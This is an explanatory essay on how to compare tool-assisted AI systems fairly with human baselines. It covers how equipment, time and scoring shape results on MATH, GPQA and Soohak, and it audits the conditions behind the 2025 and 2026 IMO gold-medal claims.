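# Comparing tool-assisted AI systems with unaided human baselines

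## What it means for an AI to have tools that the human lacked

Researchers measure what AI systems can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A score is hard to interpret by itself, because 60% may be poor on one benchmark and out of reach for most specialists on another. Test-makers therefore often collect a human baseline, the measured score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. An AI system crosses that baseline when its score first exceeds it.

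Many of these comparisons give the AI system and the people unequal equipment. The AI system may run programs, search the web, produce sixteen solutions to one problem or work for hours, while the people have only pencil and paper. An affordance is anything a test-taker may use or do beyond its own processing, including calculators, search engines, extra time and extra attempts. A tool-assisted system is an AI model together with the software it may call while working. A human baseline is unaided if the test-makers denied people the tools they would normally use, and equipped if people had their usual working tools or tools comparable to the AI system's.

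### How researchers collect a human baseline

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and a much-quoted unaided human baseline. Six university students had one hour to solve 20 problems, drawn at random from the test portion, and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and the others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who solved 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Hendrycks and colleagues describe the hand-calculation rule as artificial and offer the baseline only as a rough guide.

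How an AI system compares with a human baseline depends heavily on which people were tested. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on average. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. An AI system that scores 50% therefore beats the first group but not the second. Some projects instead recruit from paid online panels. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a baseline from 424 people on the platform Prolific, paid £15 an hour, with attention checks to screen out careless answers.

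The tools that recruits may use vary just as widely. The Prolific participants could consult the internet and even AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so their score is a poor estimate of what people do without AI. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner baseline for people with tools in *Soohak*, a benchmark of newly written mathematics from olympiad to research level. They paid 25 people, in five teams of five, $340 each and allowed any non-AI tool, including programming environments, computer algebra systems and web search for reference material. They report that conditions differed somewhat between sessions.

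Time limits also affect a human baseline. The MATH students had three minutes per problem. The Soohak teams had a nominal four and a half hours for 79 problems, and the teams with olympiad experience and undergraduate training in mathematics beat the team of researchers with doctorates. Son and colleagues attribute this partly to the time limit, which favored short contest-style solutions, rather than to any lack of ability among the researchers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It uses more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average.

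How many models outperform humans can also depend on how people's answers are combined into one score. The six MATH students averaged 71.7% and the best of them reached 90%, and either figure could be reported as "human performance". The Soohak baseline uses a third method, counting a problem as solved if at least one of the five teams solved it, which gives 50.6%, or 40 problems of 79. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, with one attempt per problem, reached 60.8% and was the only model to exceed that pooled figure, while several models exceeded the strongest single team.

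Published claims that AI outperforms people often omit facts a reader needs to judge the comparison. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, examined claims that language models had surpassed people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, and found little information on how many people took the test, how they were recruited or how much they varied. In an image-classification study that reported exceeding human performance, the human baseline was a single annotator. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, want developers to publish the number of participants and their qualifications, time and resources, among other conditions. They add that people who get too little time, poor tools or weak incentives will produce an artificially low baseline.

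### What a crossing amounts to

A model's score on the MATH benchmark can depend heavily on the tools it is given. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of running OpenAI's GPT-4 on the benchmark. Plain GPT-4 scored 42.2%, while GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version that could write and run Python programs, scored 69.7%. Code Interpreter scored 73.5% when the prompt also told it to check its answers with code, and 84.3% with a weighted vote over sixteen solutions to each problem.

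Zhou and colleagues did not compare these figures with the six students' scores, but the comparison is easy to make. Plain GPT-4 beats one of the six students. With code, it beats two and falls just short of the group's average. With code-based checking, it beats three and passes the average. With sixteen solutions and a vote, it beats four. The two strongest students outscore it in all four setups. The students' scores are the same in each comparison and come from one hour of work by hand.

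The human baseline is also imprecise. If a student solves 14 of 20 problems, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from about 48% to 85%. A two-point margin over the average of six such scores is therefore weak evidence that the AI is better, whether or not it used Python.

### How a language model uses a tool

A language model takes in text and produces text, in small units called tokens. It cannot itself run a program or open a web page. The software around it, called the harness, does that: it feeds the model the task, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and submits its answers. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* describe essentially the same loop. Take an invented exam question:

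*A savings account opens with £2,750. At the end of each year the bank adds 3.7% interest and then takes a fee of £20. After how many years does the balance first exceed £5,000?*

1. The harness sends the model the question, together with a list of the available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, what it does and what form its inputs must take.
2. The model produces a structured request in place of an answer. Here it names the Python tool and supplies a few lines of code: start at 2,750, multiply by 1.037, subtract 20, count the years, stop above 5,000.
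3. The harness checks the request and runs the code.
4. The harness adds the output, the number 20, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The result is now in the model's context, the text on which its next output depends.
5. The model continues from there. It may write the final answer or make another call, and the loop goes round until it stops calling tools or reaches a limit.

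If the code fails, the model receives the error message and can write a corrected version. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the Code Interpreter's advantage to this ability to correct errors. Python does the multiplying, while the model has to turn the English into a correct procedure and interpret the output sensibly.

The loop of tool calls is not always visible from outside. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and one request may trigger several searches before a reply comes back. The reply includes a record of the calls, but a tester who reads only the final answer could mistake a system that searched five times for a model that answered from memory. In some newer systems, the calls also occur during the reasoning. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) describes the models searching the web, running Python and cropping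 images during their chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer.

"No tools" means that the harness offers no such list, so everything in the answer has to come from the model's own output. The model can still reason before it answers, because OpenAI trains these models to produce a long internal chain of thought, try different strategies and catch their own mistakes. On the savings question, a model without tools can write out twenty yearly balances one under another, much as a student would on scratch paper. The nearest human counterpart is a person with plenty of paper and no calculator, who has considerably more to work with than a person told to answer on sight.

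### The main affordances

Written working is thus one affordance among several, and most of them have a rough counterpart on each side.

| Affordance | For a person | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Written working | Scratch paper | Text produced before the answer, often hidden from the user |
| Calculation and code | Calculator, computer algebra, programming | Code that the harness runs |
| Retrieval | Books, notes, web search | Search tools, web pages, stored files |
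| Time and computation | Minutes or hours on the clock | Tokens, running time, processing power |
| Number of attempts | Usually one answer per question | Several solutions, then a vote or a choice of the best |
| Help from others | Teammates, colleagues | Further copies of the model, or other models |
| Interface | Printed paper, a survey page, one's own computer | Text or images in the prompt, and the harness's way of submitting answers |

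Human and AI resources correspond only loosely. Son and colleagues warn that a person's time and a model's token budget are not directly comparable, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. The imbalance also sometimes favours the humans. In Soohak, people worked in teams of five and pooled their successes across teams, whereas each model had a single try. Small interface restrictions can also matter. The Prolific participants could not copy and paste, which makes looking things up slower. Better equipment does not remove every difference either. Cowley and colleagues point out that people tire over a long test, unlike an algorithm, but also bring outside experience that a narrowly trained algorithm lacks.

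Knowledge a test-taker already has is not an affordance in this sense. A model without search can still use what it learned in training, just as a student without books can still use what she has learned.

### One question, two measurements

The savings question has two parts. The test-taker must set it up (interest first, then the fee, repeated until the balance passes £5,000), and must then carry out twenty rounds of multiplication and subtraction. Write *s* for the chance of setting up such a question correctly and *a* for the chance of getting one round of arithmetic right. If any slip spoils the answer, and slips are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

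*s* × *a*²⁰.

Suppose a student always sets such questions up correctly, so that *s* = 1, and gets 97% of the rounds right by hand. Her expected score is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Suppose an AI system with Python sets up only 80% of the questions correctly but makes no arithmetical errors, so its expected score is 80%. The system beats her baseline by 26 points even though it is worse at setting up the questions, the only part of the task that both did unaided. With a calculator that she used without error, she would score 100%.

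The question mostly tested the student's ability to do careful arithmetic, but it tested the system's ability to set up the problem. Python cannot correct a faulty set-up. If a program leaves out the fee, it will return 17 years, which is wrong even though the arithmetic is right.

The figures are invented, but the pattern has at least one real example. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the IMO gold medallist in the MATH baseline missed two problems, both because of small arithmetic errors, and that expert performance would in theory be 100% given enough time. A calculator might well have prevented those errors, but it would probably have done less for the student who solved 8 problems.

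Anyone who designs or judges a comparison of this sort has to decide what a fair baseline would be, including which people to test, with which tools, for how long, and how to score them. When a tool-assisted system beats an unaided baseline, they also have to ask how much of the gap reflects ability and how much reflects a difference in equipment. This second question is a case of a distinction that the psychologist Chaz Firestone drew, and that *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* discusses, between competence (what a test-taker is able to do) and performance (what it did under the conditions of one test). The two scores alone cannot answer it. The savings example was easy only because the values of *s* and *a* were given. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues report no session in which the students had a calculator, let alone Python, so that baseline doesn't show how the six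 would have compared with GPT-4 on equal terms.

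## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

Whether unequal equipment spoils a comparison depends on what the comparison is for. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professional players behind closed doors. It could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas the game conceals, while human players see only the part where they point a camera. The developers then required AlphaStar to move a camera as well, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes the change as an effort to remove one source of unfairness. The main criticism of AlphaStar was that it controlled many units at once too efficiently. On this point the paper cites a contrary view from a commentator named Huang, who thought it was good that the system exploited its advantages because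 the research aims at techniques for complex real-world problems.

Huang and the critics can both be right. AlphaStar's speed makes it hard to judge whether it is the better strategist, but speed should count if the question is whether such a system can win by whatever means it has. (The single live loss is weak evidence about how much the camera mattered.) Whether a human baseline is fair depends on the claim being tested, so a tester has to settle on the claim before choosing the people or their tools.

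### Four claims and the baselines they need

If a researcher wants to know whether a model has an underlying ability, the model and the human should get the same help with everything incidental to that ability, and no help with the ability itself. In the savings question from the previous section, the student and the model should both have a calculator if the researcher is testing whether they can set up the problem, and neither should have one if she is testing careful arithmetic. Giving the model Python and the student pencil and paper doesn't suit either purpose.

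An employer who wonders whether a system could replace a worker needs a baseline in which the worker has the usual spreadsheets, reference books and colleagues, and the tasks resemble the job. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call this resemblance ecological validity, the similarity between a test and the setting in which people will use the system. The AI system should likewise run as the employer would run it, with its normal harness and at its normal cost. An unaided baseline may be the right one for some jobs, such as interpreting a live conversation, where the worker has little time to look anything up.

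Safety testers often ask whether a system can reach a dangerous level by any means, and a mathematician may ask the same about a useful level. Neither has a reason to handicap the system, because a determined attacker will not refrain from using code, search or a hundred attempts. The human baseline only sets the level, so it should come from people who can do the task, working under the conditions in which they would do it. If the testers deny those people their tools, the baseline will be too low and the system will pass it too early. Reliability may also matter less here. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

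What a model can do alone is different from what a person can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that could not create it alone. To test this, an evaluator would compare programmers who have the model with similar programmers who have their ordinary tools and no model.

Forecasters may want to know how fast AI is moving through the human range, from the weakest test-takers to the strongest. To measure this, they need scores from many people and several dates, all collected under the same conditions, because equipment shifts both the human range and the AI system's score. For example, on MATH, the additions that Zhou and colleagues made in a single 2023 paper took GPT-4 from beating one of the six students to beating four. Plotting those two results as if they came from successive years would suggest rapid progress, although most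 of the change was in equipment.

| Claim | What the AI system may use | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an underlying ability | Only aids that are incidental to the ability | People with the same incidental aids |
| The system could replace a worker | Whatever it would have on the job | Workers with their usual tools and time |
| The system can reach a certain level by any means | Anything available | People who can reach that level, properly equipped |
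| AI is moving through the human range at a certain speed | The same set of tools at every date | A wide range of people under one fixed set of conditions |

### Testing for an underlying ability

The claim about ability is the hardest of the four to test, because nobody can observe an ability directly. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance into linguistics in 1965 for this reason. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction, which psychologists who study infants and animals rely on constantly.

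Infants drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. Yet when experimenters show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. Poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Accommodating such constraints can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. Firestone calls tests of this kind "species-fair", and he draws three guidelines for machines from experiments in image recognition:

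- **Limit machines like humans.** Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a machine mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the machine, so that an image had to survive human-like blurring and still fool it. The altered cats then acquired visibly doglike features, and people who saw them briefly also called them dogs.
- **Limit humans like machines.** Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a co-author gave people a similarly restricted choice, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
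- **Align the task with each species.** People recognize a cropped image well until the crop reaches a critical size, and then fail abruptly, whereas machines had seemed to decline gradually. The experimenters had selected those crops using human responses. With crops selected using the machine's responses, the machine showed the same abrupt drop.

A species-fair test can still show that a machine performs worse than people, as it did with some older image-recognition networks. Kim and colleagues trained nine of these networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

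Most of Firestone's cases concern machines that fail where people succeed. The same reasoning applies equally to a person who fails because they don't have a calculator, as the IMO gold medallist in the MATH baseline probably did.

Species-fair comparison has a narrower purpose than its name suggests, though. Firestone wants to know whether machines resemble human minds, and he separates that question from the engineering goal of building capable systems. An employer or a safety tester would gain little by blurring a machine's vision. The guidelines alone do not settle even Firestone's question. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* restates all three and still concludes that it is unclear whether networks lack human-like visual effects or have only been tested unfairly.

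The same data can also show a system outscoring people without resembling them. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports a study in which 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, they agreed with the official answer in 69.7% of trials. On a task about whether remarks were supportive, they agreed in only 45%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that always gave the official answer would beat the average human baseline by 30 points and would be less like the people as a result.

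### Bias against machines, and against people

Evaluators who try not to overestimate machines can end up underestimating them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two ways this happens. "Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence, when something incidental to the task may have caused it. They give the example of a student who cannot solve a problem in her head but succeeds immediately with pen and paper. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a successful method because people use a different one. On their view, a network that learned an unusual but general way of adding would be competent at addition, but one that looked up memorized sums would not.

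Mismatched instructions alone can cause auxiliary oversight. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

In one kind of letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the test-taker must say what MNO becomes. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse on these puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the test-taker to count positions, which language models could not do effectively without a tool such as a Python interpreter.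 Millière and Rathkopf observe that people have to count too. People can, however, look back at the printed alphabet as they do so.

If Webb and colleagues are right, giving the model Python makes the test a better measure of analogical reasoning, because it removes an unrelated obstacle. In a test of counting, Python would do the counting for the model. Whether it is fair to give a model Python therefore depends on what the comparison is meant to show.

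Millière and Rathkopf defend language models against auxiliary oversight, but people can suffer from it too. Hand calculation in the MATH baseline is an auxiliary demand if the claim concerns mathematical reasoning. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics have been very skeptical about the performance of machines but much less so about how the humans they are compared with were chosen and scored. His main worry is that critics hold machines to an inflated idea of human competence. An unaided baseline can do the opposite and make people look less competent than they are.

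### Whether tools belong to the system

All of this assumes that a tester can distinguish the test-taker from its equipment, which is harder for a language model than for a student. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models are agents. A single success or failure is weak evidence, because a success may be luck and a poor prompt can hide a capability. A success must also not be a coincidence. For example, a model that a user has told to answer 57 to everything will give the correct sum of 23 and 34 without adding anything.

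They contrast this with a looser view, which they believe most practitioners hold, that a model can do something if there is any set of conditions in which it does so reliably. On the looser view, almost any model can add if a harness passes every sum to a calculator and returns the result. The requirement of non-coincidence excludes some of these cases, but it is less clear what it implies for a model that writes a correct program for Python to run, because the right answer is no accident but the adding happens outside the model.

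Whether that counts depends on where we draw the model's boundary. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and gives a score to each possible next token. They treat everything else, including an external system that executes code, as a background condition, like the lighting when an expert inspects a vase or the rule on whether he may pick it up. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, which evaluators should choose for its usefulness and can move. If testers keep some part of the surrounding software fixed in every evaluation, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model.

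Other published definitions differ on equipment, or leave it open:

- van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic language model as the model plus its harness, which includes the tool calls from the start.
- Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a computational capacity to meet the standard for a task "under ideal conditions", and a reader could take ideal conditions to include a calculator or to exclude one.
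- *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses "human-level" for matching or exceeding human accuracy on a task. The definition puts no restriction on what either side may use.

Two readers can therefore agree that an AI system is "human-level at mathematics" and have different test conditions in mind.

It makes practical sense to count the tools as part of the system, because people deploy the model and its harness together, and the combination can do things that the model alone cannot. van Duijn and colleagues mention the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably once explicit reasoning and verification steps were added. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) makes a similar point about drones, since testing each one separately reveals little about what a swarm can do.

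The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that thinking can extend beyond the brain. As van Duijn and colleagues summarize the view, a notebook that someone reliably consults can play the same role as biological memory, and should then count as part of that person's cognitive system. They compare the notebook with the external storage a harness provides, such as logs of past interactions and stored facts. If a notebook can be part of a mind, Python can be part of an AI system, and taking it away for a test would be like removing part of the system being tested.

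This argument was first made about people, so anyone who uses it to defend a tool-assisted crossing of the human baseline must apply it to people too. If reliably used tools are part of the AI system, a student's calculator is part of the student, and the MATH baseline measured students without that part. Someone who rejects the argument because tools are separate from their users must also treat the model's Python as separate from the model. Both positions require equal treatment, so a tester doesn't need to decide whether tools are part of their user. Neither position supports using a comparison between an AI system with its tools and a person without theirs as evidence that the AI has greater ability.

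Because a tool counts as part of a person's mind only if she reliably consults it, the argument supports giving people only the tools they normally work with, which may differ from the AI system's. A student who has never programmed, for example, could not count Python as part of her mind, and would gain little from it in a one-hour test.

### The skill of using a tool

A better defense of tool-assisted scores is that choosing a tool and using it well is itself an ability. A model with Python still has to decide when to call it and when to distrust the output. Testing both sides without tools cannot measure this skill, and crediting the whole improvement to Python ignores it.

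A tool ablation, which runs the same test-taker with and without a tool, cannot separate what the tool does by itself from how well the test-taker uses it, even if people and AI systems each take the test both ways. A third condition would help, in which the tester applies the tool by a fixed routine that requires no judgment from the test-taker. For the savings question, the test-taker could write out the working while software automatically computed every line of arithmetic. For web search, the tester could enter the question word for word and hand over the first few results. The gain from no tool to the automatic tool is due to the tool itself. Any further change when the test-taker uses the tool freely reflects their skill or lack of it.

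Suppose an AI system sets up 80% of questions like the savings question correctly and, without tools, gets each of the 20 yearly rounds right 97% of the time. It would score 0.8 × 0.97²⁰, or about 43.5%. Automatic arithmetic would raise this to 80%. If the system could use Python as it chose and scored 88%, because running a program helped it notice some faulty set-ups, then 36.5 points of the gain would come from the tool and 8 from skill in using it. If it scored only 70%, because it sometimes wrote faulty code or did not call Python at all, it would lose 10 points through poor use of the tool.

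How well this separates skill with the tool from the benefit of having it depends on the routine, because the tester has to decide what counts as a line of arithmetic or how many search results to hand over. The test should also include some questions where the tool doesn't help or its output is misleading. A skilled user will ignore the tool on those questions, while one who merely benefits from having it will tend to make mistakes.

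How much this matters again depends on the claim. An employer can credit the system with both parts of the gain, since both will be there on the job. A researcher studying the ability to set up problems should compare the scores with automatic arithmetic, where the student from the earlier example, who never sets up a question wrongly, leads by 20 points. To support a claim that AI systems are better than people at using tools, the comparison needs people who have the same tools and comparable practice with them.

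### Objections to judging fairness by the claim

Whether a baseline is fair depends on the claim it is meant to support, but some baselines, such as one drawn from three careless participants, are too poor to support any claim. Cowley and colleagues therefore recommend rigorous statistics and an adequate sample of people who are new to the task. These are requirements for sound measurement, and a baseline can meet all of them and still come from people with the wrong equipment for the question.

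Cowley and colleagues also recommend matching the human and algorithm evaluations as closely as possible, down to the same individual trials. This is a good default for claims about ability, but it works less well for claims about replacing workers. An accountant may use a spreadsheet where the AI system uses Python, and requiring the accountant to use Python would make the result less informative. Identical conditions can defeat the purpose even for claims about ability. Firestone notes, for example, that psychologists who study how animals and people process rewards do not pay rodents in dollars.

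Canaan and colleagues argue that AI systems vary so widely that no game could fairly compare people with all of them, and that anything with human-level intelligence in a meaningful sense would have to be human or very close to it in body, mind and social setting. They are disputing the broad claim that an AI system has reached human-level intelligence, and they may well be right that no fair baseline exists for it. But a tester can fairly establish a narrower claim, such as that one system, with a stated interface and under stated rules, beats a stated group of professionals at StarCraft.

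A more practical worry is that a developer who sees the scores first can nearly always find some claim that they support. It could test a system with Python against people without calculators, announce that AI has overtaken people at mathematics, and fall back on a "by any means" claim when critics object. Testers can guard against this by writing down the claim, and the equipment it requires, before they collect data. When a published result says that AI has passed a human baseline, readers can judge it by the claim in its headline, even if the same scores would support a more modest one.

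## Recording what each side was given

After settling on a claim, a tester can record what each side had to work with. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a useful practice case because the conditions for its human contestants are public and uniform. Each country enters a team of six school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. They may ask the invigilators to clarify the wording of a problem but may not communicate with each other or with their team leader. Every answer is a written proof, and six perfect proofs earn 42 points. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points on that year's problems, the minimum for a gold medal.

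### Tao's seven changes of format

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a former IMO gold medalist, posted a warning about such comparisons that month. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who changes the exam in one or more of these ways:

1. The students get several days for each problem. Alternatively, the exam still lasts four and a half hours, but the leader puts the students in an expensive machine inside which months or years go by.
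2. The leader rewrites the problems in a form the students find easier to work with.
3. The students may use calculators, computer algebra, textbooks, the internet and proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof.
4. All six students work on the same problem at once and tell each other about partial progress and dead ends.
5. The leader points the students towards promising approaches and steps in when one of them spends too long on a bad one.
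6. All six students give their solutions to the leader, who submits only the best.
7. If no solution is good enough, the leader submits nothing and nobody learns that the team took part.

The students still write every solution themselves, but Tao thinks a student or team who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these formats. He added that he would not comment on any company's self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition.

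Tao's estimate is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence that format has a similar effect on AI systems. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave the 2025 IMO to models that were already on sale. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one problem completely in the best of four samples. Each sample was the winner of a knockout tournament among 32 candidate solutions, with the model as judge, so the model wrote 128 candidates per problem. A UCLA professor then claimed that the same model reached the full gold-medal score when only the software around it was changed. Nobody had independently verified this when Epoch AI reported it. If the claim is right, the same model can solve one problem or five, depending on that software.

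Even the MathArena result has conflicting descriptions. The mathematician Emily Riehl writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that none of the commercial models produced a completely correct solution. She and Epoch AI may have counted the four samples differently.

### The two gold-medal claims of 2025

A reader can audit a claim by going through Tao's list and writing down, for each item, the condition for the people, the condition for the AI system, and whether the two are the same, different or unknown. It also helps to note who vouches for each entry. Lines for computing power and grading are worth adding to the list.

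In the announcement reproduced in the post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI stated that it had followed the contestants' rules: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, the official problem statements, and proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) gives more detail about the system but less about which aids it worked without.

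| Condition | Contestants | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.5 hours for three problems, twice | Same | Same |
| Computing power | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wording of problems | Official text | Same | Same |
| Tools, books, internet | None | None | A collection of solved problems; tools and internet not stated |
| Teamwork | None | Not stated | Several lines of solution in parallel; number not stated |
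| Hints | None during the exam | Not stated | General tips on IMO problems |
| Choice of the best answer | None; each student submits their own | Not stated | Model combined candidate solutions before answering |
| Silent withdrawal | Scores are public | Possible | Not stated |
| Grading | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medalists | IMO coordinators |

Both companies kept to the contestants' time limit, but neither said how much computing power it used. Tao's time machine analogy illustrates this gap. With enough hardware, a company can do a very large amount of work in four and a half hours, so its conditions will match the students' only in clock time.

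The collection of solved problems is hard to classify because Luong and Lockhart say only that they gave the model "access" to it. They mention it just after describing how they trained the model, which may mean that the model learned from the solutions beforehand, as contestants study past papers. In that case, the collection is prior knowledge and not an affordance. If the model could look up the solutions during the exam, it had reference material that the contestants lacked.

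The hints are probably a smaller advantage. Google DeepMind put general advice on IMO problems into the model's instructions, and contestants get plenty of such advice from their coaches before the exam. Students have to remember it, whereas the model could refer to it throughout. But the hints are still far less help than Tao's leader gives, because the leader reacts to what each student is doing.

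In Tao's terms, Google DeepMind's "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them, resembles teamwork, choosing the best answer, or a mixture of both. Riehl similarly writes that models often generate several solutions and grade them to select the strongest, much as several students might work separately and submit only the best solution. She doesn't show that either company did this in 2025. OpenAI's table entries for teamwork and choice of answer must stay blank because Alexander Wei, who led its project, avoided detail about the setup when someone asked about the unsolved sixth problem. Epoch AI says that both experimental models had only a single submission, so nobody outside the system picked the best of several entries after grading.

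Silent withdrawal is the hardest item to check because it leaves no trace. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of reaching gold, and each announces its result only if it succeeds. The chance that the public hears of at least one gold medal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and it never hears about the failures. Even if every announcement were accurate, readers would overestimate how reliable these systems are. An auditor therefore needs to know who had entered before anyone saw the problems, and with how many models.

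### Who vouches for the conditions

The proofs are the best-supported part of both claims because the companies published them and any competent mathematician can check them. Luong and Lockhart also quote Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, who confirmed Google DeepMind's score of 35 points.

A volunteer who helped set and grade the 2025 exam wrote in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best". The volunteer distinguished between consulting a few individual graders and sending solutions through channels that everyone in charge of the exam had endorsed. At a dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company, which the volunteer does not name, approached graders with laptops and asked them to grade their model's solutions on the spot. Dolinar's statement suggests that Google DeepMind's grading was more formal than that,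 but the complaint is a good reason to ask how graders received the work and whether they knew who had written it.

Nobody outside the companies vouches for the other conditions. Riehl and The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, both report Dolinar's statement that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power, any human involvement and whether the results can be reproduced. Luong and Lockhart likewise note that the IMO reviewed the answers but not the system or the process. There is no particular reason to disbelieve OpenAI's claim of "no tools", but an audit should record it as the company's statement, not as an IMO finding.

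### Would the aids have made a difference?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted Tao's objections as valid but thought they changed the conclusion very little. He argued that 99.99% of high-school students would still almost always score zero if they were given all of Tao's aids at once, except proof assistants, internet search and hints clear enough to earn the first point on a problem. He also thought it fair for an AI system to run many processes in parallel, since it can do so in the real world too.

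This is a good reason to doubt that the aids account for most of the models' scores. Extra days and five equally lost teammates will not help a student who does not know how to begin an olympiad proof. If the models really had no tools or internet access, their scores are strong evidence of mathematical ability well beyond that of ordinary students.

Mowshowitz's argument doesn't show that the models were as good as gold medalists, though, and Tao's example was about students already close to a medal. The United States has about 17 million high-school students, so setting aside 99.99% of them leaves 1,700. Nat McAleese, an AI researcher, estimated at the time that about 20 were at gold-medal level. The argument doesn't cover the other 1,680 or so, for whom an extra day or a good teammate might matter most. Both models also scored exactly 35, so an aid worth a single point would have made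 the difference between gold and silver.

Mowshowitz's argument excludes search and proof assistants, which he concedes could rescue an ordinary student, so it depends on knowing that the models did not have them. For OpenAI's model, the evidence is the company's own statement. Luong and Lockhart say only, on this subject, that their model worked in natural language from start to finish.

Epoch AI discounts the result for a different reason, which would apply even if the conditions had been identical. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale where the hardest score about 50. He gave the five problems that the models solved ratings between 5 and 25, and the sixth a 50. Epoch AI argues that existing systems could already solve problems like the first five, so the main advance was in reliability. A record of each side's equipment would not show how hard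 the problems were, because both sides had the same ones.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

The companies' scores rose again the following year. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, each announced a perfect score on the 2026 problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

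The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and had to submit their solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading within a set time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules also prohibited human intervention during the test. This is closer to what the volunteer grader had asked for in 2025, which was public conditions set by someone outside the AI companies. But the published accounts leave out how long the time limit was, whether the models could use code or search, how many solutions they generated, and how much computing power they used.

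The missing information about search matters more because solutions to IMO problems usually appear online soon after the exam. A model that received the problems later and had internet access might have found a proof instead of working one out. No report suggests that this happened, but a statement that the models were offline would have ruled it out.

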